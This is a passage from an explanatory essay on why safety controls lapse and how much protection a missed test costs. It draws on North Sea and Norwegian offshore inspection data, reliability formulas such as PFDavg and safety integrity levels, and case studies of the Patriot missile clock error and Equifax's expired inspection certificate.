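Maintenance backlogs have also persisted. The Press and Journal's *HSE documents lay bare ‘alarming’ safety failings in North Sea* reported on 28 inspection letters, released after a freedom of information request, that raised serious issues at 15 installations. The largest safety-critical backlog Energy Voice found in the letters was 17,800 hours on the Magnus platform, about nine years of work for one full-time technician. HSE told Energy Voice that the industry's backlog was still higher than before the Covid-19 pandemic.

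A large backlog can partly reflect cautious reporting. Offshore Engineer (2016) relays the view that companies reported more safety-critical backlog than they needed to, because under-reporting would get them into trouble with HSE.

### How upkeep lapses

Most lapses start with ordinary decay. Companies schedule tests and repairs to counter it, but a control loses this protection when somebody postpones the work. Powell mentions skills shortages and long waits for materials, either of which can turn a short delay into a long one. Postponing a test is also easy to justify because the equipment usually passed the last one.

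People can also do maintenance on time and learn little from it. KP3 inspectors found performance standards so general that nobody could measure whether equipment met them. The standard for a shutdown valve, for example, needs to state a maximum closing time. Without one, a technician can truthfully record that the valve closed, even if it closed far too slowly to stop a leak in time.

Modifications cause a different kind of lapse. When engineers move a pipe, replace a controller or install a robot, they may disconnect a safety function or leave new equipment out of the test schedule. KP3 inspectors found that companies were poor at carrying out requests to change their maintenance routines. The schedule can then go out of date, and a technician who follows it will miss whatever has changed.

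Records also get lost. In 2009 HSE warned that smaller, specialised companies were taking over ageing platforms, often with new maintenance software, and that this could interrupt the flow of information to managers. It urged sellers to pass on maintenance histories. A buyer who does not know that a valve has stuck before has no reason to test it more often. Even companies that keep good records may not use them. UKOPA (2025), an association of pipeline operators, says one of the industry's shortcomings is that companies did not review inspection findings for trends or change how often they tested in response.

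False alarms lead people to disable controls that still work. If a gas detector gives one false alarm a month and a real leak occurs once in 20 years, operators will deal with about 240 false alarms for each real one. Silencing the detector will almost always seem to have been the right decision, so the taped-down reset buttons described earlier are predictable. A better sensor, or a second detector to confirm the first, would reduce the temptation more than a stricter rule against taping the buttons down.

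Any of these faults can last when it is unclear who is responsible for the control. For a long time, the Norwegian regulator struggled to get test results for blowout preventers from the oil companies because the drilling contractors often held the data. In 2014 and 2015, it made contractors responsible for reporting on the preventers they maintained. Responsibility for the missing padlock at Buncefield was similarly unclear between the manufacturer and the contractor.

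Missing rules cause fewer lapses than one might expect. One example is isolation, which means safely separating a piece of equipment from the rest of the plant before anyone works on it. In HSE's *Offshore process isolation failures present major accident hazard risk* (2025), the inspector Scott Templeton says that most British operators have isolation procedures that broadly follow the official guidance, but that people do not follow them.

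### Cost and workload

In a 1997 article, *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen offered an explanation for why people leave a control in disrepair for years. He pictured an organisation's daily practice as a point moving inside three boundaries: economic failure, an unacceptable workload, and unsafe operation. Managers push practice away from economic failure and staff look for ways to save effort, so practice drifts towards unsafe operation. People feel the costs and the workload every day, but may not see the safety boundary until they cross it. Each step towards it saves a little money or time and usually does no harm, so nobody has to decide to take a large risk.

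Rasmussen relied heavily on accidents such as the Bhopal gas leak, the Chernobyl explosion and the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge, whereas KP3's supporting evidence comes from inspections of working installations. Powell traces the poor condition of British platforms to low oil prices in the 1990s, when companies cut their offshore workforce and then did less maintenance. He adds that financial analysts keep giving managers cost benchmarks, which sustains the pressure to spend less, while no similar process pushes them to reduce risk. His explanation is a regulator's judgement, and HSE did not measure how budgets affected equipment.

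Owners of mobile drilling rigs have commercial reasons to maintain them, since they earn money when a rig is ready for hire, clients audit rigs before hiring them, and a rig can be resold. The ten rigs in KP3 were in better overall condition than fixed platforms, but their safety-critical equipment was no better maintained. Deluge systems, and the doors and ventilation of the refuges where crews shelter, caused particular concern. Commercial pressure may therefore improve the upkeep of equipment that earns money without doing much for equipment needed only in an emergency. This evidence is suggestive at best, because there were only ten rigs and they were smaller and simpler than the platforms.

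The collapse in the oil price that began in 2014 allows another check. Norwegian operators cut back on work offshore. If these savings had quickly damaged safety controls, more controls should have failed their tests, but the results were mixed. Between 2014 and 2017, the share of failed tests rose from 3.7 to 4.2 percent for downhole safety valves and from 1.7 to 2.3 percent for blowdown valves, but fell from 2.5 to 1.5 percent for relief valves and from 0.8 to 0.6 percent for deluge valves. These figures do not show a general rise in failures, though damage from deferred work may take longer than three years to appear.

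The figures for 2025 fit the workload part of the theory better. According to Havtil, companies spent 10 percent more hours on preventive maintenance of fixed installations than in 2024, yet the backlog nearly doubled, to its highest level since 2015. Hours on projects and modifications rose by 28 percent. However, the backlog of preventive maintenance critical for health, safety and the environment fell somewhat. Overloaded companies apparently protected the most important work, which is consistent with Rasmussen's account only if something counteracts the drift.

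If the installations with the deepest cuts had no more failed controls than the others, that would be strong evidence against the theory. Outside researchers cannot make that comparison from the published RNNP results, because Havtil replaces installation names with letter codes.

### Getting used to a fault

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986, when a seal in a booster rocket failed and seven people died. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) uses interviews and NASA documents to reconstruct years of earlier decisions. Hot gas had damaged the seals on previous flights, and the design did not allow for such damage. Each time, engineers analysed the damage and concluded that enough margin remained, and they came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. The people involved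 mostly followed NASA's rules, so enforcing those rules more strictly would not have stopped them.

The Buncefield level gauge closely fits this pattern: it kept sticking, and supervisors kept freeing it while the depot went on filling the tank. The Norwegian test data offer another possible example. Blowdown valves had failed to meet the industry norm of 0.5 percent every year from 2011 onwards, and in 2016 the norm was raised to 1 percent. Several installations are still far above the new norm. The norm may have been relaxed to fit the failures, or the old one may simply have been unrealistic for that kind of valve. To tell which, one would need to know why it was changed.

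Vaughan's explanation depends on people seeing the deviation and no longer regarding it as a problem, but often they still regard it as one. In the RNNP survey for 2025, Havtil found that more than 40 percent of respondents believed inadequate maintenance had led to poorer safety. They rated this statement more negatively than any other about the safety climate. Only about a quarter of the offshore workforce responded, and people with complaints may have been more likely to answer. Even so, many of the people closest to the equipment evidently do not regard the lapses as normal.

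The managers at Watson Grinding were still discussing the repair shortly before the explosion, so they seem to have been postponing it rather than accepting the fault. If records showed that people kept calling a fault unacceptable but lacked the money or authority to repair it, that would be evidence against Vaughan's account in that case. Her account also cannot explain the Buncefield switch, because the staff did not know it was disabled and so could not have got used to it.

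### Safety gives no signal

In a 1987 article, *Organizational Culture as a Source of High Reliability*, the American organisational psychologist Karl Weick called reliability a "dynamic non-event". People have to keep adjusting and repairing things to prevent accidents, but a day without accidents looks the same as if they had done nothing. Managers see what maintenance costs but rarely see an accident it prevented. Weick drew on observations of organisations such as air traffic control, and his argument is more conceptual than statistical.

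KP3 supports the idea. Powell found that many companies monitored injuries to workers but neglected the warning signs of major accidents. Injury figures were the only regular feedback that managers had on safety.

Upkeep should therefore improve when companies make hidden faults visible, and RNNP has done this for more than two decades. Havtil reports a positive trend for many kinds of equipment that used to miss the industry norm, and suggests that companies may have become more aware of the quality of their controls and tests. The regulator had no comparison group of companies that did not report, so other changes in the industry could explain the trend. Persistent problems with blowdown valves also show that publishing a failure rate does not ensure a repair.

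Weick's explanation also does not cover faults that people knew about, since the supervisors at Buncefield and the managers at Watson Grinding had plenty of signals. If companies kept neglecting controls just as badly after their boards received clear test results, a lack of signals could not be the main reason for the neglect.

### Hindsight, and the plants that had no accident

Rasmussen and Vaughan both reasoned largely from disasters, as does Havtil when it says that deficient maintenance has often contributed to major accidents. People who start from an accident already know the outcome, which changes how they see the earlier decisions. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of little-known historical events and told some of them the outcome. Those who were told judged that outcome more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer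 as if they did not know it. Similarly, a deferred repair can look like an obvious warning after an explosion, even though it was one of hundreds on a list at the time.

Investigators also see a biased selection of plants. They can show that a site with an accident had neglected its controls, but they rarely check how many sites without an accident had done the same. The Norwegian results give a rough idea. In 2025, 20 of the 65 installations that tested blowdown valves, about three in ten, had results worse than the norm. If poor results were spread independently, an installation with all eight kinds of equipment in the table would have about an 80 percent chance of at least one such result. Poor results probably cluster on the worst installations, which would lower that figure. Yet no accident killed anyone on the Norwegian shelf that year, and none of the five significant gas or oil leaks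 ignited.

Finding a lapse after an accident is therefore weak evidence that the company was unusually careless. It can still be good evidence about the cause if the investigator can trace how the lapse contributed to the accident. The CSB's argument about Watson Grinding rests on what the fan and the tank valve would have done to the gas, so it does not depend on how many other companies had disconnected their detectors.

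Test data have the opposite weakness. They cover plants without accidents, but include only the faults that the tests can find. The faulty controls at Watson Grinding, Buncefield and the Macondo well could all have counted as passes in such data. On mobile rigs off Norway, drilling blowout preventers failed only 5 of 14,088 function tests in 2025, not counting leak tests. This low failure rate is reassuring about the functions the crews tested, but less so about hidden wiring faults like those on the Deepwater Horizon.

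## How much protection does a missed test cost?

The Norwegian results show how often testers find that safety equipment has already failed. The equipment may be needed on any day between tests, so the danger also depends on how long each fault goes unnoticed. Engineers combine the two in the average probability of failure on demand (PFDavg), the chance, averaged over time, that a control does not act when needed.

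### Deriving the average

Suppose that a single shutdown valve protects a building from a gas leak, and that it fails silently at an illustrative constant rate of 2 failures per million hours. In *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, Lundteigen and Rausand use the same rate for a component tested once a year, and calculate that it would last about 56 years on average before its first failure. Skipping one of these tests will therefore almost always have no consequences.

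Let λ be the rate of silent failures per hour, τ the number of hours between tests, and t the time since the last test. Assume for now that each test reveals every fault and that a technician repairs it at once, which leaves the valve as good as new. With a constant rate, the probability that the valve has failed by time t is 1 − e^(−λt). When λt is small, this is very nearly λt. The probability then climbs in an almost straight line from zero just after one test to λτ just before the next, and its average is half the final value:

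PFDavg ≈ λτ/2

*Calculation of system reliability metrics*, a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), also gives the exact formula for PFDavg, 1 − (1 − e^(−λτ))/(λτ), which matters only when tests are far apart. A year has 8,760 hours, so with yearly tests λτ is 0.0175 and PFDavg is about 0.0088, which means the valve would fail to close on roughly one demand in 114.

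PFDavg is also the share of time the control is out of action, which here averages 77 hours a year. In most years the valve works throughout, but in the rare year when it fails, it stays out of action for about six months on average before the test reveals the failure.

The share of tests that the valve fails is λτ, or twice PFDavg. Norwegian downhole safety valves failed 2.8 percent of their tests in 2025, so their PFDavg would have been about 1.4 percent if the tests found every fault.

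If the technician misses one yearly test, the probability keeps rising for another year, from 0.0175 to 0.035. It averages 0.026 over that year, three times the usual average.

### Safety integrity levels

Two international standards set targets for PFDavg. IEC 61508 covers electrical and electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 covers those in the process industries. Both use four safety integrity levels. For controls that face a demand less than once a year, Green and Bell (2017), in *Proof Testing… A key performance indicator for designers and end users*, give these bands:

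| Safety integrity level | PFDavg | Factor by which the control reduces risk |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |

A level applies to the whole control, from sensor to valve. When each part is reliable, the control's PFDavg is roughly the sum of the PFDavgs of its sensor, logic unit and valve. If all three had the same PFDavg as the example valve, the total would be 0.026. The control would reach only level 1, although each part's PFDavg would be low enough for level 2. The standards also set requirements for design quality, so a low PFDavg is not sufficient for a level. To keep the arithmetic simple, the rest of this example treats the valve as the whole control.

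With yearly tests, the valve is only just within level 2. PFDavg reaches the level 2 limit of 0.01 when the interval is 10,000 hours, so the valve would drop to level 1 if the yearly test regularly ran about two months late. With one test in five years, PFDavg is about 0.043. Green and Bell give a similar example with a slightly lower failure rate, 1.6 per million hours, in which the control meets level 2 with yearly tests and drops to level 1 when the interval is two years.

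### Tests that miss some faults

According to HSE, companies' calculations typically include the assumption that proof tests reveal every silent fault. Suppose instead that the yearly test confirms that the valve moves but not that it shuts tightly. Green and Bell list this among the common reasons for an imperfect test. Suppose also that the test reveals 70 percent of silent faults and that the other 30 percent wait for an overhaul every ten years. With c for the test coverage and T for the time between overhauls, the formula becomes:

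PFDavg ≈ cλτ/2 + (1 − c)λT/2

The faults that the yearly test can find contribute 0.006, and the others contribute 0.026. The total of 0.032 is almost four times the figure for a perfect yearly test. The test finds most faults, but the ones it misses account for about four-fifths of the risk because they last ten times as long.

Running the same valve test every six months would reduce PFDavg only to 0.029. A better yearly test that revealed 85 percent of the faults would reduce it to 0.021. A manager who tracks only whether tests are overdue would miss both the problem and the improvement.

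Some faults stay hidden even after an overhaul. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) divides silent failures into those that proof tests reveal and those that only a real demand reveals. For the second group, T is the time until the next demand, and people may discover the fault through an accident.

### Time in bypass

A valve in bypass cannot act, however recently someone tested it. Engineers therefore add the share of time the control is out of service while the plant keeps running. One week a year is 168 hours out of 8,760, which adds 0.019. This is more than twice the 0.0088 from the valve's silent failures, and it brings the total to 0.028, which is level 1. Just over three days of bypass a year would reduce protection as much as the silent failures do.

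Lundteigen and Rausand call the time when a control is bypassed "known unavailability". Staff can take precautions during a bypass, but a leak may also be more likely than usual during the work that required the bypass.

A control that someone has disconnected, like the gas detection at Watson Grinding, has a PFDavg of 1.

### From probability to accidents

Engineers estimate how often accidents will happen by multiplying PFDavg by the frequency of demands. The table assumes that a dangerous leak occurs once every ten years and causes an accident whenever the valve fails to close.

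| Upkeep of the valve | PFDavg | Level | One accident in about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect test every year | 0.0088 | 2 | 1,100 years |
| Perfect test every year, and one week a year in bypass | 0.028 | 1 | 360 years |
| Yearly test that reveals 70% of faults, overhaul every ten years | 0.032 | 1 | 310 years |
| Perfect test every five years | 0.043 | 1 | 230 years |
| Disconnected | 1 | None | 10 years |

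In all of these cases except the last, a single plant would be unlikely to have an accident in its lifetime, so its operators could not tell from its history which case it was in. A company with 100 such plants would expect an accident about every 11 years if it tested yearly, and every two or three years if it tested every five years.

By the same figures, missing one test raises the probability that the valve has failed by 0.0175 during the extra year. With one leak every ten years, this adds about 0.0018, or 1 in 570, to that year's chance of an accident.

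Multiplying in this way is an approximation, because a demand also reveals whether the valve works. For this reason, Hokstad's *Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems* derives a PFDavg that depends on the demand rate. *An Exact Formula for the Hazardous Event Frequency* gives a single formula for low, medium and high demand rates. In the example, the simple product overstates the accident frequency by a few percent with yearly tests and somewhat more with five-year tests, but the order of the cases stays the same.

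### Adding a second valve

Suppose that the company installs a second, identical valve in the same pipe, so that the gas stops if either one closes. Engineers call this a one-out-of-two arrangement. If the valves fail independently, the probability that both have failed at time t is about (λt)², and its average between tests is:

PFDavg ≈ (λτ)²/3

This comes to 0.0001. Multiplying the two valves' averages would give (λτ)²/4, which is too low if technicians test both valves on the same day. NTNU explains that a failed valve is more likely to be near the end of its test interval, when the other valve has also had more time to fail.

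On paper, the second valve reduces PFDavg by a factor of 86. Most of that benefit disappears if some causes can disable both valves at once, as poor maintenance did to the breakers at Salem. The simplest model of common-cause failure assigns a fraction β of each valve's silent failures to shared causes:

PFDavg ≈ [(1 − β)λτ]²/3 + βλτ/2

If β is 10 percent, independent failures contribute 0.00008 to the remaining risk and shared causes contribute 0.00088, about 91 percent of the 0.00096 total. The second valve therefore improves protection about ninefold.

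Until recently, values of β for the oil industry came mainly from expert judgement and nuclear data. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six installations and found that shared causes were more common than reliability calculations typically assumed. It suggested a β of 12 percent for shutdown valves, compared with 5 percent in a 2013 industry handbook. In the example, this change would raise the pair's PFDavg from 0.0005 to 0.0011 and lower the pair from level 3 to level 2. The new values may still not fit a particular plant, since some installations had no common-cause failures in certain types of equipment and others had a great many. PDS Forum's *PDS Data Handbook* (2021) has since updated the values using more field data.

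How much a third valve would help depends on the model. The simple model assumes that a shared cause always disables every valve, so a third valve would leave the 0.00088 contribution from shared causes unchanged. NTNU considers this assumption often unrealistic and describes an alternative from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, in which a shared cause may disable only some of the valves. Under that method, a third valve would halve the contribution from shared causes.

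Testing the two valves six months apart, instead of on the same day, requires no new equipment and, by NTNU's calculation, reduces the risk from independent failures by 38 percent. That part of the risk is already small. The benefit is larger if a technician who finds one valve seized immediately checks the other, because a fault that affects both would then last three months on average instead of six.

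Putting both valves in bypass for the same week each year would still add 0.019 to the pair's PFDavg, about 20 times its value without bypasses. Bypassing one valve at a time, for a week each, would add only about 0.0003.

### Choosing a test interval

The same formula can show how often to test. Reliability-centred maintenance, which Nowlan and Heap set out in 1978, has four basic tasks. Three aim to prevent a part from failing: inspecting it for early signs of failure, overhauling it before it reaches an age limit, and discarding it at an age limit. The fourth, the failure-finding inspection, looks for hidden failures that have already happened, as a proof test does. The method requires scheduled maintenance for every part with a hidden function.

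The failure-finding interval is the time between these inspections. To find it, an engineer decides how often an accident would be tolerable, divides by the frequency of demands to get the highest acceptable PFDavg, and rearranges the formula:

τ = 2 × PFDavg/λ

If the company in the example tolerates one accident in 1,000 years and expects a leak every ten years, the valve can fail on at most one demand in 100. The interval between tests is then 10,000 hours, or about 14 months. If the company tolerates only one accident in 10,000 years, the interval falls to 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

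Very frequent tests can reduce protection if they take the control out of service while the plant runs. If each test disabled the valve for eight hours, testing every 1,000 hours would add 0.008 to PFDavg, eight times the target of 0.001. Even at the best interval, about four months, PFDavg would be 0.0057. To lower it further, the company could shorten the tests, stop the gas during them, or install a second valve that stays in service. Nowlan and Heap point out that instruments or other design features can usually make a hidden failure evident, which removes the need to wait for an inspection.

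### Where the calculation goes wrong

If the failure rate is constant, a working 20-year-old valve is no more likely to fail tomorrow than a new one. Nowlan and Heap held that this is roughly true of complex equipment, which can fail in many ways, unless one kind of failure dominates. Simple items with one or a few ways to fail often become less reliable with age, and a valve stem that slowly corrodes may behave like this. If the failure rate has doubled, so has PFDavg. Ageing also makes long test intervals more dangerous. If an overhaul at each test renews the valve, but its failure rate then rises in proportion to the time since the overhaul, extending the interval from one year to five multiplies PFDavg by about 25, compared with 5 for a constant failure rate.

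The formula also assumes that every test returns the probability of failure to zero, but a test can leave a control disabled, as the lever on the Buncefield switch showed. If one test in 100 left the valve disabled until the next test, this would add about 0.01 to PFDavg, whatever the test interval. That is more than the valve's own silent failures add with yearly tests.

Systematic errors are mistakes in design, specification or installation, such as the opposed coils on the Deepwater Horizon. They can be present from the first day and in every copy of a device, so they do not build up at a steady rate between tests. NTNU notes that IEC 61508 quantifies only random hardware failures. SINTEF's method also accounts for systematic failures by adding a term that does not depend on the test interval, but someone has to estimate that term.

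Finally, the failure rate is often an assumption. Designers take it from handbooks, databases or manufacturers, but the valve may operate in harsher conditions than those sources assume. Hauge and Lundteigen (2008), in *Guidelines for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase*, stress that conditions at each plant strongly affect how often its safety equipment fails. If the true rate for the example valve were 6 per million hours, its PFDavg with yearly tests would be 0.026, while the design documents would still show 0.0088. Hauge and Lundteigen also report that the test interval in a plant's maintenance system sometimes conflicts with the one in its safety analysis.

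Ageing, systematic errors and faults caused by tests all make the true PFDavg higher than the calculated one. An assumed failure rate can be too high or too low, but experience with the equipment can correct it.

### Correcting the failure rate from experience

Hauge and Lundteigen recommend re-estimating failure rates about every three years from the faults found during tests, normal operation and real demands. The basic estimate is the number of silent failures divided by comparable components' total hours in service. In their example, a plant has 35 blowdown valves with an assumed rate of 2.9 failures per million hours. One valve fails in three years, or 920,000 valve-hours, so the new estimate is 1.1 per million hours.

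One failure is weak evidence, and the 90 percent confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 5.2 failures per million hours. Hauge and Lundteigen therefore combine the new data with the original estimate, using a Bayesian calculation that gives the new data more weight as they accumulate. Here, the original estimate counts as much as one failure in about 350,000 hours of service. Adding the plant's record makes two failures in about 1.27 million hours, or 1.6 per million.

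The rules for changing the test interval are more cautious. Engineers may consider doubling the test interval only if the observed failure rate is less than half the assumed rate and the whole confidence interval is below the assumed rate. They must halve the test interval if the observed rate is more than twice the assumed rate and the whole confidence interval is above it. The blowdown valves have a low enough observed rate for doubling, but their confidence interval is too wide, so the test interval stays the same.

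Green and Bell are stricter, and would generally change the assumed failure rate only if experience turned out worse. This keeps a company from relaxing its tests after a lucky run, but the company may go on testing reliable equipment more than necessary.

Either approach needs a lot of equipment. Hauge and Lundteigen's method requires about 130 valve-years without a silent failure before engineers can be 90 percent confident that the rate is below 2 per million hours. A plant with 25 similar valves could collect that much evidence in just over five years, but a plant with one valve would need about 130 years, so it would have to rely on data from elsewhere.

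A later paper, *New method for updating failure rates and proof test intervals* (2020), offers another way to judge the interval, by comparing the PFDavg that a group of components achieves in service with the limit set for that group. This directly checks whether the equipment protects well enough. SINTEF's *Guideline for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase* (2023), which updates the 2008 guideline, also includes methods for updating failure rates and optimising test intervals.

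These methods can correct the rate only for faults that people find. If the yearly test reveals 70 percent of the example valve's silent faults, the test records will show a rate of 1.4 per million hours instead of 2. An engineer who took this for the full rate would calculate a PFDavg of 0.006, when the true figure is 0.032. The valve would look better than originally assumed because the test misses some of its faults.

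Real demands test the control under actual conditions. Hauge and Lundteigen describe plants where software reports after each shutdown which valves and other devices operated and which did not. Someone still has to review the report and investigate the failures.

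## How does safety software stop working when nothing wears out?

Safety software usually stops protecting because its conditions change. The valve calculations assume that hardware decays and develops faults at some rate as it does. A program's instructions stay the same over time, and it will do the same thing as long as its conditions also stay the same.

Safety software can stop working when a credential it needs to read traffic expires, or when a tiny numerical error grows with every hour the program runs. Someone can update another program that the software depends on, or correct a setting in one place and forget the others. A company can also open a new route into its network, such as a second web address, that bypasses the filter. The filter still works on everything it receives, but it doesn't receive dangerous requests sent through the new route.

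### A clock error that grew by the hour

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot air-defence missile battery protecting the air base there did not engage the Scud. In *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, traced the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

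When a Patriot radar detects something that resembles a Scud, the computer uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it will be next. The system then searches only a small region around that position, called the range gate. If the object appears there, the system confirms that it is a Scud and can track it, but the system loses the missile if the range gate is in the wrong place.

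The computer's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers from the moment the system started. To convert the count into seconds, the program multiplied it by 0.1. Computers store fractions in binary, and a tenth has no exact binary form, just as a third has no exact decimal form. The digits run 0.000110011001100… and never end, so a computer has to cut them off somewhere. The Patriot's registers, which hold numbers during a calculation, were only 24 bits long. The computer scientist Robert Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992), showed that cutting the number off after 23 binary digits makes it too small by one part in 2^20, or about one in a million:

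stored tenth = 0.1 × (1 − 2^−20)

After 100 hours the clock had counted 3.6 million tenths of a second, so the calculated time was too short by:

3,600,000 × 0.1 × 2^−20 ≈ 0.3433 seconds

This matches the figure in GAO's table, which shows how far the range gate shifted as a battery kept running:

| Hours since the last restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
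| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

According to the Army's Patriot Project Office, the system could not track a Scud once the range gate had shifted by 50 percent, which happened after about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

### Why a partial correction made the error matter

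The rounding error does not fully explain the failure. As Skeel pointed out, tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, not on the time since the system started. If the computer converts both times in the same slightly wrong way, subtracting one from the other cancels almost all of the error. For two pulses a second apart, the remaining error is about a millionth of a second, in which a Scud moves roughly two millimetres.

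Skeel learned that an improvement to the software had stopped the error from cancelling. Programmers modified the roughly 20-year-old software several times during the Gulf conflict to cope with fast ballistic missiles. One change added a more accurate routine for converting clock time. The program needed that conversion in about half a dozen places, but the programmers did not insert the new routine in all of them. After 100 hours, a time converted the old way was short by 0.34 seconds. The computer could subtract that time from an accurate one, treat two pulses one second apart as if they were 1.34 seconds apart, and look for the missile too far along its path.

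GAO's report attributes the error to the 24-bit conversion and does not mention the missing calls to the new routine. Skeel does not name his source for the missing calls, but they would explain why an error common to both times did not cancel, which GAO's report does not explain. If he is right, the old rounding error was nearly harmless until someone corrected it in some places but not others.

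### Why restarting helped

Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero, which removed the accumulated error. GAO found that a restart every few hours would have prevented any significant shift, so restarts were in effect maintenance, though nobody had scheduled them as such.

The Patriot's designers had not expected to need them. They built the system to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft flying at up to about twice the speed of sound, and expected it to stay in one place for only a few hours to avoid detection. In the Gulf, the Army mostly put batteries in permanent positions and used them against missiles flying at about five times the speed of sound. Both changes increased the shift, which grows with running time and target speed.

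The formula for the shutdown valve does not fit this failure, because the valve has a small chance of failing at any time, whereas a Patriot battery with this software would track Scuds for about 20 hours and then stop. If its crew restarted it every 100 hours, it would be unable to track them 80 percent of the time, but the clock error would never disable it if they restarted it every 12 hours. A test just after a restart would always pass, so a useful test would have to run for as long as crews ran the system in the field. The Army ran an endurance test after the war.

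### What the Army knew before the attack

The Army had evidence of the problem two weeks before the attack. On 11 February, the Patriot Project Office received Israeli data that showed a 20 percent shift after eight hours of continuous running. The shift was proportional to time, so Army officials could have calculated the 20-hour limit with simple arithmetic. They did not, and they assumed that other crews ran their systems for less than eight hours at a time.

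They corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they sent a message warning Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but they did not say how long was too long. The battery at Dhahran must have last restarted on about that day or earlier. Because wartime transport was slow, the corrected software arrived on 26 February, the day after the attack. They could have sent a message instructing users to restart the system every few hours, which would have required no transport.

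US commanders had chosen not to record how their own Patriot batteries performed, so they depended on data from Israel to find the fault. The Patriot had no built-in recorder, and the commanders believed a portable one might shut the system down unexpectedly, which was an understandable fear in a war.

The clock error explains why this battery did not track the Scud, but the 28 soldiers might have died even if the clock had been accurate. Skeel noted that people had seriously doubted whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

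### An expired certificate at Equifax

Equifax, one of the three largest US credit reporting companies, kept a control in place for over a year after it had stopped working. In 2017 attackers stole personal information about at least 145.5 million people in the United States and nearly a million elsewhere. *Data Protection* (2018), from the same audit agency, since renamed the Government Accountability Office (GAO), bases its account on Equifax's documents and interviews with its officials.

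The attackers entered through a website where people could dispute errors in their credit reports. Much of the site's traffic was encrypted, so Equifax had installed a device to decrypt it and send it to two security tools, one to detect intrusions and one to block them. The device needed a valid digital certificate, an electronic credential that authenticates a server and expires on a fixed date. When the certificate expired, the device stopped decrypting the traffic.

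A forum post, *Chain of causality in Equifax breach (expired certificates disabling IPS capabilities)*, quotes a congressional report that explains why nobody using the website would have noticed the failure. The device failed open, meaning that by default it let traffic through even when the certificate had expired. The two security tools behind it could not read encrypted traffic, so one expired certificate left both unable to inspect it. If the device had failed closed, the dispute website would have stopped working on the day of expiry, and someone would probably have renewed the certificate within hours. Customers would have had an outage in the meantime, and avoiding outages is a common reason for choosing to fail open.

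The attack began on 13 May 2017 and lasted 76 days. According to the House Oversight Committee's staff report (2018), the attackers found a file of unencrypted usernames and passwords that gave them access to 48 unrelated databases. Their 9,000 queries to these databases returned unencrypted personal data 265 times. GAO adds that they removed the data in small amounts through encrypted connections, so that it looked like normal traffic.

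On 29 July a network administrator making routine checks found the problem and replaced the certificate. Once inspection resumed, the administrator recognised signs of an intrusion, such as abnormal use of system commands. The attack had been under way for more than two months. Equifax blocked several internet addresses and took the website offline the next day.

### Ten months or nineteen?

Official accounts differ on how long the device was not working. GAO says the certificate expired about 10 months before the breach, while the House Oversight Committee says the device was inactive for 19 months. The figures differ partly because GAO's period ends when the breach began, while the committee's ends when Equifax renewed the certificate. Adding the 76 days of the attack to GAO's figure gives only about twelve and a half months.

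The rest of the difference comes from a disagreement about when the certificate expired. The passage quoted in the forum post gives the date as 31 January 2016, based on documents the committee had obtained. That is two days short of 18 months before the renewal, so even the committee's date does not give 19 months. GAO's account of the certificate comes from Equifax officials, and GAO did not independently verify the company's security controls. The committee's specific date is probably the better evidence, which would make the lapse about 18 months. On either date, the device could not inspect encrypted traffic at any time during the attack.

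A certificate contains its expiry date, so this failure is entirely predictable, unlike a valve's. Protection is lost only for as long as the renewal is late. If a certificate lasts a year and someone always renews it a month late, the device provides no protection for one month in 13. That is a PFDavg of about 0.08, near the weak end of safety integrity level 1, even if nothing else goes wrong with the device.

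### What Equifax knew, and what inspection could have prevented

Some people at Equifax knew that certificates were missing. Security Boulevard's *Equifax Data Breach Could Have Been Entirely Preventable* (2018) quotes an entry in an internal list of vulnerabilities from 20 January 2017, almost four months before the attack. The entry said that the inspection devices lacked certificates and that this limited the company's view of web-based attacks. Whoever wrote the entry knew of the fault and that it still needed repair, as with the disconnected detectors at Watson Grinding.

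The House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* states that Equifax had let more than 300 certificates expire, including 79 for monitoring business-critical domains. Tech Monitor, a trade publication, reports that 67 of the company's web applications could not have generated intrusion alerts for almost two years.

Two other silent failures, one in Equifax's warning system and one in its network scanning, helped the attackers get in. On 8 March 2017 a US government cybersecurity team had announced a flaw in Apache Struts, a widely used software package that the dispute website ran on. Two days later, unidentified people scanned Equifax's systems for the flaw and found it. The website's code had not changed that week, but the website had become less safe because strangers now knew how to break into it. According to GAO, Equifax sent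 the warning to its system administrators, but the mailing list was out of date, so the people responsible for installing the fix never received it. The company also scanned its own network about a week after the announcement, but the scan missed the flaw on the dispute website.

A working inspection device would probably have shortened the attack, though it would not have corrected the flaw or kept the attackers out of the website. The best evidence that it would have helped is that the administrator recognised the intrusion soon after the traffic became readable, despite the attackers' efforts to blend in. Someone would still have had to read the alerts in May, when the signs may have been fainter. Equifax's officials also blamed weaknesses unrelated to the certificate: the databases were not isolated from one another, and nothing limited how many queries a user could run.

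### Gaps in Microsoft's security logs

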